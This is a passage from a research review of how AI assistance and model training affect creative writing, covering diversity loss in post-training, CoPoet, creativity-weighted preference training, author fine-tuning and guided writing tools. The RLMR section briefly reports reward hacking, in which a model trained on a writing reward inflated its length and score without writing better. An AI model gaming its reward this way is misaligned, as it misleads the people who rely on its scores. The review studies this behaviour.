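In Hosanagar and Ahn's Human Creativity design, ChatGPT drafted the whole story and the results were about as good as under Copilot, which suggests that people don't always need to keep the drafting. Chen and Chan's result may differ because their ghostwriter could decide the content of the advertisement as well as its wording, while the students had fixed the content in their outlines. If so, the harm comes from letting the AI choose the content, and letting it draft does little damage. An experiment that gave the ghostwriter a detailed human outline would test this.

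Free chat, the other unresolved case, improved short texts in Venice but made no difference to the quality of ideas in either of Maier and colleagues' experiments. The Venetian task rewarded well-written prose, which ChatGPT is good at producing. The car task rewarded a useful new idea, and people chatting freely may not have known what to ask for. That explanation would fit the finding that wording matters, but the tasks and raters differed, so comparing the results can't confirm it.

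### Assigning each stage at random

An experiment could settle most of this by assigning planning, drafting and revising separately, each to a person or to an AI. That makes eight combinations, from a person doing everything to an AI doing everything. The same person would do all the human stages of a story, as a real writer would. The experiment would need to run with both a weaker and a stronger model to show which results depend on the model.

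The design is efficient because every participant helps to answer every question. To estimate the effect of planning, for example, the researchers would compare the half of the stories that a person planned with the half that an AI planned. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 350 stories for each model. Finding out whether planning matters more when the AI also drafts would take about 1,400 stories to detect a difference the same size. All of the experiments described here are smaller than that.

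Each participant would also write a solo story, with half writing it first and half last. That would remove the uncertainty about practice and boredom that affects Hosanagar and Ahn's results.

Settling the dispute about ideas and wording needs a separate experiment with four groups of writers. The first would get a premise of a dozen words from the AI and no further help. The second would use their own premise and have the AI polish their sentences, with instructions not to change the content. The third would get both kinds of help, and the fourth neither. If Atzori and colleagues are right, the AI's premise alone would add little, but Doshi and Hauser's results suggest it would add something.

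A final group should use the AI however they like, as most people outside a laboratory do. When Jo and Raghavan's story writers had that freedom, most asked the AI for a complete draft, but they had planned beforehand because the researchers required it. Only the final group could show whether many writers would plan first without being told to.

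## Models trained for creative writing compared with general-purpose models

The experiments on dividing the work between a person and an AI all used general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Companies train these models to help with almost any task, and that training seems to make their writing more polished and more alike. Some researchers have therefore trained models specifically for creative work. There is good evidence that this improves the text a model produces, but hardly any on whether it improves what people write with the model's help.

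### How assistant training narrows a model's writing

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To turn it into an assistant, they usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on preferences between pairs of answers. Many developers also reward it for correct answers on tasks that a program can check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how post-training affects variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models released with a copy from every training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt from each model and measured the average distance in meaning between them. On story prompts, the distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for the two finished assistants, but an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories to the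 base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions trained only on rewards, without example answers or preferences, kept nearly all the variety, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons.

The sameness was in content rather than wording, since one of the assistants used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model. The assisted stories in Jo and Raghavan's trial showed a similar pattern.

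Part of the explanation is how preference training treats a mild preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. People may hardly care which one a sentence uses, but the trained model will pick the same one nearly every time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the formula for the model that this training aims at:

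new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a base model opens half its stories with a storm and half with a funeral, and 60% of people prefer the storm. The usual method sets the gap between the two rewards at ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. With β at 1, the model would open with a storm 60% of the time, matching people's tastes. With β at 0.1, the odds become

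1.5^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

and the model opens with a storm about 98% of the time. Nobody involved disliked funerals very much.

Raters' preferences may add to this. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which people tended to favour answers that a base model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives were equally correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a few outputs even when many would be equally good.

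Training examples also affect how varied a model's output is. One Olmo assistant lost 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 kinds of task, when it was fine-tuned on text from only two other AI models. The other assistant, whose examples came from more sources, had lost 38% at the same stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data. Models from different companies also share patterns. When *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked six models to name unrelated words, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers in all three model families.

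Fine-tuning on human work may reverse some of this narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to social surveys. Beforehand, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people repeated one another. With enough human examples, all four came close to the human level. The same happened with computer programs, where some of the models had started out too varied. Survey answers and programs differ from stories, but the results suggest that fine-tuning on varied human writing can make a narrow model more varied.

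### CoPoet, a poetry assistant from 2022

CoPoet was an early attempt to train a model for co-creation. In *Help me write a poem*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and He (2022) wanted a tool that would follow a poet's instructions, such as to write a line about love or a line that rhymes with "rainbow". They reasoned that people are good at planning a whole poem and models are good at finding a line that fits.

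Training the model required pairs of instructions and matching lines of poetry, which nobody had collected, so the team worked backwards from existing poems. They took a line, chose an instruction template that it satisfied, and filled in the template from the line. For example, "Awash in the tears of soldier's wives" became the answer to a request for a line about "tears" that ends in "wives". They found rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, and for requests to continue a poem, they quoted the previous line in the instruction. They also varied the phrasing so that the model wouldn't learn to respond only to the word "write". They trained on 808,180 of the resulting 873,574 pairs and set aside the rest to check the training.

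They used the pairs to fine-tune several existing models and picked the best, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared it with InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions of all kinds. They included 26 of the training pairs in InstructGPT's prompt. Crowdworkers then judged lines that the two models had written for the same instructions, and a majority vote of three workers decided each question.

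| Instructions | Followed by CoPoet | Followed by InstructGPT | Fluency, CoPoet (0–1) | Fluency, InstructGPT (0–1) | CoPoet's line judged more creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar templates and topics (82) | 86.2% | 76.9% | 0.739 | 0.794 | 53.8% |
| Familiar templates, new topics (82) | 92.5% | 86.5% | 0.773 | 0.781 | 56.7% |
| Two requests combined (78) | 77.6% | 55.2% | 0.697 | 0.751 | 47.7% |

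CoPoet's clearest advantage was on requests that combined instructions. Asked for a line that contained "soul" and ended in "yellow", InstructGPT used both words but put "yellow" in the middle. InstructGPT was more fluent in every comparison, and the creativity votes were so evenly split that chance could explain the difference. Tuning made CoPoet better than InstructGPT at following a poet's instructions, even though CoPoet is about a sixteenth of the size, but it did not make CoPoet's lines noticeably more creative.

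### Did CoPoet help people write better poems?

The team then had 50 crowdworkers each write a four-line poem with CoPoet, ranked the poems, and kept 15 of the workers. These 15 wrote 50 poems with CoPoet on topics they chose and 50 alone on the same titles, and nobody wrote on the same title twice. A separate group of 49 people compared the two poems for each title, with three people judging each pair without knowing how either poem was written.

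Evaluators preferred the poem written with CoPoet 57% of the time and the solo poem 43%. The writers rated CoPoet's helpfulness 4.3 out of 5. In 86% of the assisted poems, more than half of the content came from its suggestions.

The 57% is less impressive than it looks. According to *Help me write a poem*, the team took a majority vote for each of the 50 pairs. But 57% of 50 is 28.5, and half a pair can't win. The true count might have been 28 (56%) or 29 (58%). If people had no preference at all, they would choose the assisted poem in 25 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of

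√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5

A result of 28 or 29 wins is about one standard deviation above that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 32% of the time for 29 wins and 48% of the time for 28.

The figure may instead be a share of the 150 individual judgements, since both 85 and 86 out of 150 round to 57%. If judges had no preference, the expected count would be 75 with a standard deviation of about 6.1, and a gap at least that large would occur about 9% to 12% of the time. That overstates the evidence, because three people's judgements of the same pair of poems aren't independent. If the true preference is 57%, a study would need about 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

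The design also favoured CoPoet in two ways. The team chose its 15 writers for the poems they had written with the tool, which probably excluded people who write well alone but badly with an assistant. The assisted writers also picked topics they wanted to write about, while the solo writers had to use titles that someone else had chosen.

The CoPoet study doesn't show whether tuning a model for poetry makes it more helpful to writers, because nobody in the study wrote with InstructGPT. It compared CoPoet with InstructGPT only on single lines that the models wrote by themselves, and it compared writing with CoPoet only to writing without help. Even if the assisted poems were better, InstructGPT's more fluent lines might have helped just as much. A rhyming dictionary might also have provided some of the benefit, since judges tended to choose poems that rhymed.

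### Training a model to be original

CoPoet was trained to follow instructions. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) tried to train originality directly by changing the preference training that makes assistants similar to one another.

They started from direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (*w*) and one rejected (*l*). For each pair, it computes

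ℓ = log σ( β log[p(w)/p₀(w)] − β log[p(l)/p₀(l)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value of ℓ rises as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Ordinary training raises the average of ℓ over all pairs. Ismayilzada and colleagues multiply each ℓ by a weight, so the quantity to minimise becomes

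loss = − average of (λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality) × ℓ

The four scores describe the preferred answer, each from 0 to 1, and the λs are their weights. Diversity is the answer's distance in meaning from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how far the spread of meanings among the answer's words differs from the usual spread in those other answers. Surprise is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, and quality is a score from a model trained to predict people's preferences.

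Suppose people preferred each of two answers to some other answer. The safe one scores 0.2 for diversity, 0.1 for novelty, 0.1 for surprise and 0.9 for quality. The odd one scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the λs for diversity, novelty and surprise are 1 and the λ for quality is 0, the weights are 0.4 and 2.1, so the odd answer counts about five times as much. If the λ for quality is also 1, the weights are 1.3 and 2.6, so the odd answer counts only twice as much. The training never favours an answer just for being odd, because the weight only matters if people preferred that answer to another.

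Ismayilzada and colleagues took their preference data from creativity research, collecting more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests. They trained two small open models on 42,058 English preference pairs. Models trained for novelty, diversity or surprise did best on the measure they were trained for. Adding a quality score to the training raised quality but lowered the other measure.

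Part of that success is circular, because the researchers scored the models with the same measures of novelty, diversity and surprise that they had used in training. The novelty measure also counts any departure from the usual range of meanings, so a text with an unusually narrow range can score as novel.

A test with people is more informative, though it was small. In 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions, participants chose the more creative of two texts. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four rivals, including GPT-4o, and the version that also used the quality score did slightly worse. With five versions and four rivals, each pairing had only about 16 comparisons, and a version would need to win at least 13 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The models trained for creativity were also more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even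 when nobody asked for it.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method that intervenes earlier, keeping good but rare answers when researchers select the training pairs, so the standard loss can stay the same.

### Rewarding good prose that sticks to the brief

Creative work often comes with constraints, such as a 15-word limit on a slogan. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model only for good writing makes it worse at meeting such constraints. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several drafts, another model scores them, and training makes above-average drafts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The scoring model had learned from 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had picked the better one.

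Their solution was to have a second model check whether each draft met the brief, then subtract a penalty from every draft that didn't. The penalty is just large enough to pull those drafts below the group's average. In one example, three drafts have scores that add up to 19. One of them scores 8 but breaks the brief. The average is 6.3, so training would normally encourage that draft. To push it at least one point below the average, the penalty has to be

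(3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4

The draft's score falls to 4 and the average falls to 5, so training now discourages it.

| How they trained Qwen2.5-32B | Writing score | Complex instructions met |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Reward for writing only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Reward for meeting the brief only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Simple average of the two rewards | 7.13 | 73.9% |
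| Penalty method | 7.93 | 79.0% |

The model trained with only a writing reward also wrote longer and longer texts, reaching an average of more than 1,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its reward kept rising while it got worse at following instructions. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without writing better.

An AI judge scored the writing on a benchmark that covers academic, financial and political writing as well as literature. Human evaluators also compared the models on 200 tasks. They preferred the penalty method's text to the writing-only model's 45.5% of the time, and to the averaged-reward model's 33.5% of the time, with the rest ties or losses. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which neither figure supports. The two lower figures are safer to rely on, and they suggest a modest improvement.

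Liao and colleagues didn't report whether the model's texts became more alike. Their method still trains on people's preferences, so it could have that effect.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

The strongest evidence that tuning improves a model's prose comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. When models imitated well-known authors from a prompt alone, trained readers disliked the results, while general readers liked them. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors.

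They built the training pairs by working backwards from finished text, much as the CoPoet team had. They cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. The model then learned to write the passage from its description. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data and checked that the model's output didn't copy the books.

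| Chance of choosing the AI's excerpt over a human's | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, trained readers | 27% | 58% |
| Writing quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, trained readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closeness to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The trained readers' verdict on quality reversed narrowly, to a 58% preference for the fine-tuned AI (95% interval about 52% to 63%). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that experts preferred the fine-tuned AI in 62% of cases. The two figures agree if the 62% counts majority verdicts.

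Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the traits that make AI prose recognisable. The AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés had explained part of the trained readers' dislike of flagged text, but after fine-tuning they explained almost none of it. How much an author had written made little difference. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 that the trained writers would charge, though the $81 excludes the editing a book would need.

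The prompted and fine-tuned conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted excerpts came from three models and imitated 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and imitated 30. The fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt per author, so the fine-tuning result rests on 30 pieces of AI writing, even though readers compared each with three human-written excerpts.

The test also measured drafting, where AI is already strong, but not planning, which seems to matter more for variety. People and models received a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt, taken from the author's real passage, and were asked to write it in that author's style. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) suggests that supplying this detail matters. Its automated measure of writing quality placed award-winning authors above every language model when the models' prompts didn't include detailed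 content. But that measure was trained partly on paragraphs by award-winning authors, which may have biased it towards them.

Fine-tuning can also help much smaller models. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024) compared GPT-4o with a fine-tuned version of BART, a small model that predates ChatGPT. GPT-4o's film synopses were more coherent, but only 3% of them contained a surprising association, versus 15% of BART's. As with CoPoet, the smaller tuned model had strengths that the larger one lacked.

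### From better suggestions to better work

None of this shows that a tuned model makes people write better. A novelist working with a model fine-tuned on good books might get better sentences to borrow, and the editors in McGuire and colleagues' study did stay close to the drafts they received. But Merali's experiment and Holzner and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 suggest that a stronger model doesn't always lead to better assisted work.

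Better suggestions might even do harm in some cases. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports interviews with 21 of the trained writers after they learned that they had preferred some AI excerpts to human ones. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. They had only judged the AI's text, so the interviews can't show how writing with AI would affect them. But if lost confidence makes people try fewer ideas, as McGuire and colleagues suspect, a model that writes better than its user could lead the user to contribute less.

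The effect on variety is just as uncertain. A poet using an assistant trained on their own books might stay more distinctive than one using ChatGPT. But if thousands of poets shared one tuned assistant, their poems could still converge on a single style, though a different one from ChatGPT's.

### The missing three-group experiment

To show that creative tuning helps writers, researchers would need to have some people write with a creatively tuned model, some with a general-purpose model and some alone, and have outside raters score the results. No such experiment appears to have been published, though it would be feasible. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 175 people per group, or 525 in all. Both models should start from the same base model and use the same interface, so that only the tuning differs.

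*IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) came close to this comparison in a much smaller study. Twelve computer science graduate students each wrote three stories: one alone, one with a model that filled in blanks, and one with a version of that model tuned to respond to requests such as "add a description" or "give a cause". Seven students preferred the tuned version, four the plain one, and one writing alone. The students kept about 87% of the words the tuned model wrote and 69% of the plain model's. But nobody outside the study rated the stories, so it doesn't show which tool produced better ones. The plain model also wasn't a general assistant, since it had been adapted to fill in blanks.

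Two projects from 2026 have three conditions but don't compare tuned models with general-purpose ones. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compares no AI, one general assistant and two assistants with specialised roles. *Incipit* proposes a study of short-fiction writing with different kinds of structured help. It recommends rating the outline and the prose separately, and letting writers edit everything the AI produces, because otherwise the study would test the model rather than the collaboration. Both recommendations would also suit a study of tuned models.

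The closest experiment to date is about essays. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He of the CoPoet team hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base GPT-3 model and one with InstructGPT. With either model, pressing a key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

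| | Alone | With GPT-3 (base model) | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays' main points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Share of main points that were unique | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of the text written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or alone, by about 8% compared with solo essays. Essays written with GPT-3 were not reliably more alike than solo ones. People used the two models about equally often and accepted around 70% of the suggestions from each, so heavier use of InstructGPT doesn't explain the difference. The added similarity came from the sentences InstructGPT supplied, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before.

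This is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't have to make people's writing more alike, and that assistant training is partly responsible when it does. It is also the best reason to think that a different kind of training could help. But Padmakumar and He didn't have anyone rate the essays, so we don't know whether the essays written with InstructGPT were also better. GPT-3 was also a base model, not one tuned for creative writing, and people arguing about what students should learn at school have less room to be original than people inventing a story.

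## General-purpose models with guided prompts and workflows

Instead of fine-tuning a general-purpose model, designers can use it as released and choose its instructions, the order of the work and what the AI may contribute. This costs little, and the same instructions can often be moved to a newer model. Researchers have tested some of these designs by having people work with the same model with and without them. A similar comparison is missing for creatively tuned models.

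### Leading the author through the steps

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A long prompt tells the model to lead the writer through seven steps: defining the goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting, revising, copyediting and a final review. At each step the model must ask the writer to do something, such as choose between two structures or say which points resonate. It must also keep its messages short and its edits small, so that the writer doesn't have to approve pages of new text at once.

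Two more AI components support it. A monitor logs which steps the pair has covered and reminds the model of skipped steps and unanswered questions. A reviewer reads the draft as a member of the intended audience. It is given the text and the goal but not the conversation, so it should be less likely to miss the same problems as the pair. Authors can still ask for anything at any point.

Fourteen graduate students tested the design by writing two blog posts each, one with CoWriter and one with a plain assistant. The posts were 750 to 1,000 words long and covered everyday topics, such as how smartphones affect families. The plain assistant used the same model and had a chat window, a shared document and ten research papers to draw on, but it lacked the seven steps, the monitor, the reviewer and CoWriter's precise citations. This is a strong baseline because it resembles what many people already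 use, and because any difference can't be due to a better model.

| Authors' preference | CoWriter | Plain assistant |
|---|---|---|
| More engaging | 11 | 2 |
| Less mentally demanding | 9 | 3 |
| More willing to publish the post under their own name | 11 | 1 |
| Would rather use it in future | 11 | 1 |

Writers found CoWriter less demanding than the plain assistant, even though it sent them more messages per session (25 compared with 16). But CoWriter wrote 27% fewer words in total, and a short message is easier to check than a long draft. Its sessions were also slightly shorter, at 62 minutes compared with 68.

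Five readers compared the finished posts without seeing how they were written. They mostly preferred the CoWriter posts for fluency and interest, and most clearly for self-expression and a more human style. All the writers had instructions to include their own opinions and experiences, and CoWriter repeatedly prompted for them, so the readers may have been rewarding writers who followed the assignment more closely.

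Amar and colleagues also report that CoWriter got 235 direct responses to its questions and suggestions, compared with 109 for the plain assistant. Much of that gap arose because CoWriter's prompt tells the model to keep asking. The share of questions and suggestions that writers answered is a fairer measure, and it rose only from 47% with the plain assistant to 57% with CoWriter.

The study shows that guidance can improve people's experience of writing with AI, and it can probably improve some of what they write. It is weaker evidence about creative work, because a blog post based on research papers has a lot of content to organise before drafting starts. Amar and colleagues warn that expert and creative writers "may prefer less guidance". A novelist who finds the plot by drafting might not be able to state a goal at the start.

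A badly chosen workflow can also make writing worse. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* found that students who worked strictly before or after the AI wrote worse stories than solo writers. CoWriter's workflow is looser, and about a third of the moves between activities in its sessions went back to an earlier activity.

### Different assistants for different writers

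CoWriter guides every author in the same way, so it has no obvious means of keeping their work different. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tried giving writers different help. They suspected that Doshi and Hauser's assisted stories were more alike because GPT-4 received the same request for every writer on a topic.

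Researchers first gave GPT-4 the same prompt 30 times, asking for a story about an adventure on a different planet. Then they had another model invent ten personas by combining traits such as cultural background, thinking style and literary taste. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots as each persona. The most distinctive plots were those it wrote as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, including one about a hotel that drifts off into space.

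| Plots compared | Average similarity (0–100) |
|---|---|
| 30 answers to the same GPT-4 request | 90.99 |
| Plots by the same persona | 87.41 |
| Plots by different personas | 82.93 |

Nearly half of the drop from 90.99 to 82.93 appears among plots by a single persona, so differences between personas can't explain all of it. The persona plots came from a newer model, and Wan and Kalman asked for 31 of them in one request, which lets a model avoid repeating itself. Those changes might have produced some of the variety without any personas.

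Wan and Kalman then recruited 100 people in the UK to write eight-sentence stories and analysed 97 of the stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask for one plot and some could ask for up to five. The software drew each plot at random from the 300 persona plots. The table shows how much more alike the assisted stories were than the solo stories in the same experiment.

| Change in similarity | Doshi and Hauser, one request for everyone | Wan and Kalman, ten personas |
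|---|---|---|
| One idea | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five ideas | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither decrease is statistically significant. But the 95% intervals run from about −1.4 to 0.5 for one idea and from −1.3 to 0.6 for up to five, so the experiment makes increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely. In a further analysis, stories written with one persona plot were more varied than solo stories (P = 0.019), but a more cautious version that counts each story only once didn't confirm this (P = 0.064).

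The experiment had no group that received ordinary GPT-4 plots, so the comparison with uniform help depends on another team's experiment, which used different writers and a different model. Wan and Kalman also didn't have anyone rate the stories, so it's unclear whether personas keep the gain in quality from AI help. An unusual plot, such as one about alien balloon animals, might be harder to turn into a good story than a conventional one.

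Assigning personas at random could work even for a service with many users. With ten personas, only about one pair of users in ten would share one, and the average similarity of their plots would be

0.1 × 87.41 + 0.9 × 82.93 ≈ 83.4

If users chose their own persona, most of them might choose Carlos, and the average would move towards 87.4.

### Scores instead of suggestions

In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (2025), de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues had AI models score ideas for originality while people were producing them. Because the AI wrote nothing, it couldn't put the same words into everyone's work, and people had to improve their ideas themselves. The models were trained for scoring rather than being a general chatbot, but the design still depends on what the AI is allowed to contribute.

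One experiment included 554 people of varying expertise online, and another included 36,198 visitors to a year-long museum exhibit. Some participants proposed solutions to real-world problems and others made sketches. Feedback significantly raised originality in both kinds of task. With 36,198 people, even a tiny gain would be statistically significant, so the museum result is better evidence that the effect appears outside the laboratory than that it is large.

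The gains came partly from people changing their view of how original their own ideas were. Someone who thinks using a brick as a doorstop is original has no reason to keep looking until they see a low score. The evidence for this is a mediation analysis, which has the same weakness as McGuire and colleagues' analysis of confidence. The researchers controlled who got feedback, but not what people thought of their ideas.

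Earlier experiments offer some help with the question of why feedback works. CREO, a creativity laboratory at the Université du Québec à Montréal, gave people scores based on distance in meaning while they listed unusual uses for objects, and compared them with a different group each time:

| Comparison group | People | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 120 | People would have done as well anyway |
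| Random scores | 250 | Any score would do |
| Repeated reminders to be creative | 264 | People only needed a push |

People who got real scores were more original in all three experiments. But the random scores lowered people's mood, so discouragement could explain part of the gap in that experiment. The reminders did not lower mood, which makes them the more convincing control.

In a further experiment with 230 people, CREO stopped the feedback before the last of three tasks, and the gain in originality carried over to that task. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, by contrast, students' creative gains disappeared when they lost access to the tool. But people who had received feedback in CREO were no better than the others at judging which of their own ideas were original, and both groups were already fairly accurate. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on self-evaluation, although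 people could become stricter about all their ideas without getting better at ranking them.

They may instead have learned what earns a high score. Distance in meaning correlates much more strongly with people's ratings of novelty than with their ratings of creativity, so a person who aims for a high score could end up with far-fetched ideas. If everyone aimed to score well on the same measure, their ideas might also become more alike, though these experiments didn't test that.

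### Developing an idea together

Most experiments observe people during a single session, so they can't show whether people get better at working with AI. *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation* (Luan, Kim and Zhou, 2025) reports three experiments on repeated use.

One experiment randomly assigned 162 people to work alone or with a chatbot on ten problems in a row, such as saving water or keeping a park clean. Raters scored the solutions for novelty and usefulness. According to Rice Business Wisdom's *What's the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?*, people with the chatbot did significantly better in the early rounds but didn't improve. People working alone got better with practice and had caught up by the seventh round.

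The evidence that the chatbot users did not improve is fairly strong. Their scores rose by 0.01 points per round (standard error 0.12), and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10. They are unlikely to have gained more than about 2.2 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, over the whole experiment.

The researchers then had 166 people act as the personnel team of a steel company and solve three problems with ChatGPT, including long coffee breaks and employee theft. Scores again stayed flat. People used ChatGPT in three ways: they asked it for ideas, offered their own ideas for it to respond to, or developed an idea with it by exchanging criticism and refining the idea. Only joint development was associated with higher scores, and people did less of it as the rounds went on. One participant began by asking ChatGPT to expand on one suggestion and compare it with another,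 but by the last problem was pasting in the brief and accepting the response.

Luan and colleagues call this decline the main reason the pairs failed to improve, which seems too strong. In the ten-round experiment, they estimate that the decline lowered the pairs' scores by 0.17 points per round, or about 1.5 points (0.15 standard deviations) between the first round and the last. Without the decline, scores would have risen by about 0.15 points per round, and that estimate isn't reliably different from zero. People also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who refined their ideas may have cared more about the task.

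The last experiment addresses that objection. Another 166 people solved one problem with the AI, and some of them read a page of tips before solving the next. The tips were to pick a few ideas and develop them by giving feedback, combining, reframing or trimming ideas, or setting limits such as a budget. Only the group that read the tips improved significantly from one problem to the next. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025), Kim said that improvement came "only when we introduced a deliberate intervention".

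This is good evidence that the tips helped, but it covers only one further problem. People might follow the advice once and then go back to asking for more ideas. The group without the tips also read nothing in their place. Telling people that there is a key to creativity may make them try harder, and giving the other group a reminder to be creative, like CREO's, would have tested that.

"Joint development" can also involve little work from the person. In a conversation that the researchers present as a success, a participant asked ChatGPT for a clothing-recycling plan and then sent eight more messages, including four requests for something shorter or simpler and others to merge its plans or concentrate on one part. The participant ended up with monthly workshops on reusing old clothes. ChatGPT wrote every version, and the participant chose what to keep. Choosing can be valuable, as the experiment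 with selected haiku suggests, but it isn't the exchange of criticism that the tips describe.

### Would the structure help without the AI?

Some or all of the gains might come from the structure rather than the AI. The advice to plan before drafting, and to refine one idea instead of collecting ten, is old. Amar and colleagues based CoWriter's steps on studies of people writing alone and in teams, some of which had already linked goal-setting, brainstorming and outlining to better texts. The tips in the last experiment by Luan and colleagues are written for use with AI, but people could combine, trim and reframe their own ideas without it.

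To find out, researchers need a group of people who get the same structure and no AI. Invented scores on a ten-point scale show why:

| | No guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Person with AI | 5.5 | 6.1 |

In this example, the guide adds 0.6 points whether or not the person has an AI, and the AI adds 0.5 whether or not the person has the guide. Researchers who compared only the two AI groups would find the 0.6-point gain and might credit it to better collaboration, even though the guide, as a printed checklist, would help a solo writer slightly more than the AI would. If people alone with the guide scored 5.0 instead, the guide would help only those with an AI, and the gain would come from better collaboration.

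None of the experiments on CoWriter, the tips or the AI questions tested guidance without AI. Amar and colleagues compared guided and unguided AI. Luan and colleagues compared people with and without an unguided chatbot in one experiment, and AI users with and without tips in another. Maier and colleagues included a group without AI, but no group that answered a fixed list of questions on paper.

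The missing group would need a guide as close as possible to what the AI users get. For CoWriter, that could be a card with the seven steps and the same invitations, such as "write down three points and circle the one you care about most". For the tips, it would be the same page without the references to AI. Everyone should have the same amount of time, because a guide could otherwise look better just because it made people work longer. Outside raters should score the results without knowing which group they came from.

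A study comparing guided people with and without AI would help a teacher who already hands out a checklist decide whether to add a chatbot. Testing whether the guide helps AI users more than solo writers would require groups with all four combinations of guide and AI, and about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

Personas need a different control. Wan and Kalman could give some writers plots by ten human authors and others the ordinary GPT-4 plots. If the human plots kept the stories as varied as the persona plots did, the benefit would come from giving people different starting points, which doesn't require AI. Feedback has the best controls so far, because CREO's random scores and reminders show that people gained from the information in the scores. Still, a group that scored its own ideas after each answer would show how much of the gain comes from stopping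 to judge.

A further group could use AI without a person. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, some AI pairs had separate roles, with one generating ideas and the other evaluating them. A general-purpose model could similarly follow a guide's steps and criticise its own drafts. If its work scored as high as that of people using AI with the guide, the guide would have improved the AI's writing and the people would have added nothing to its quality, though they might still care about having written it.
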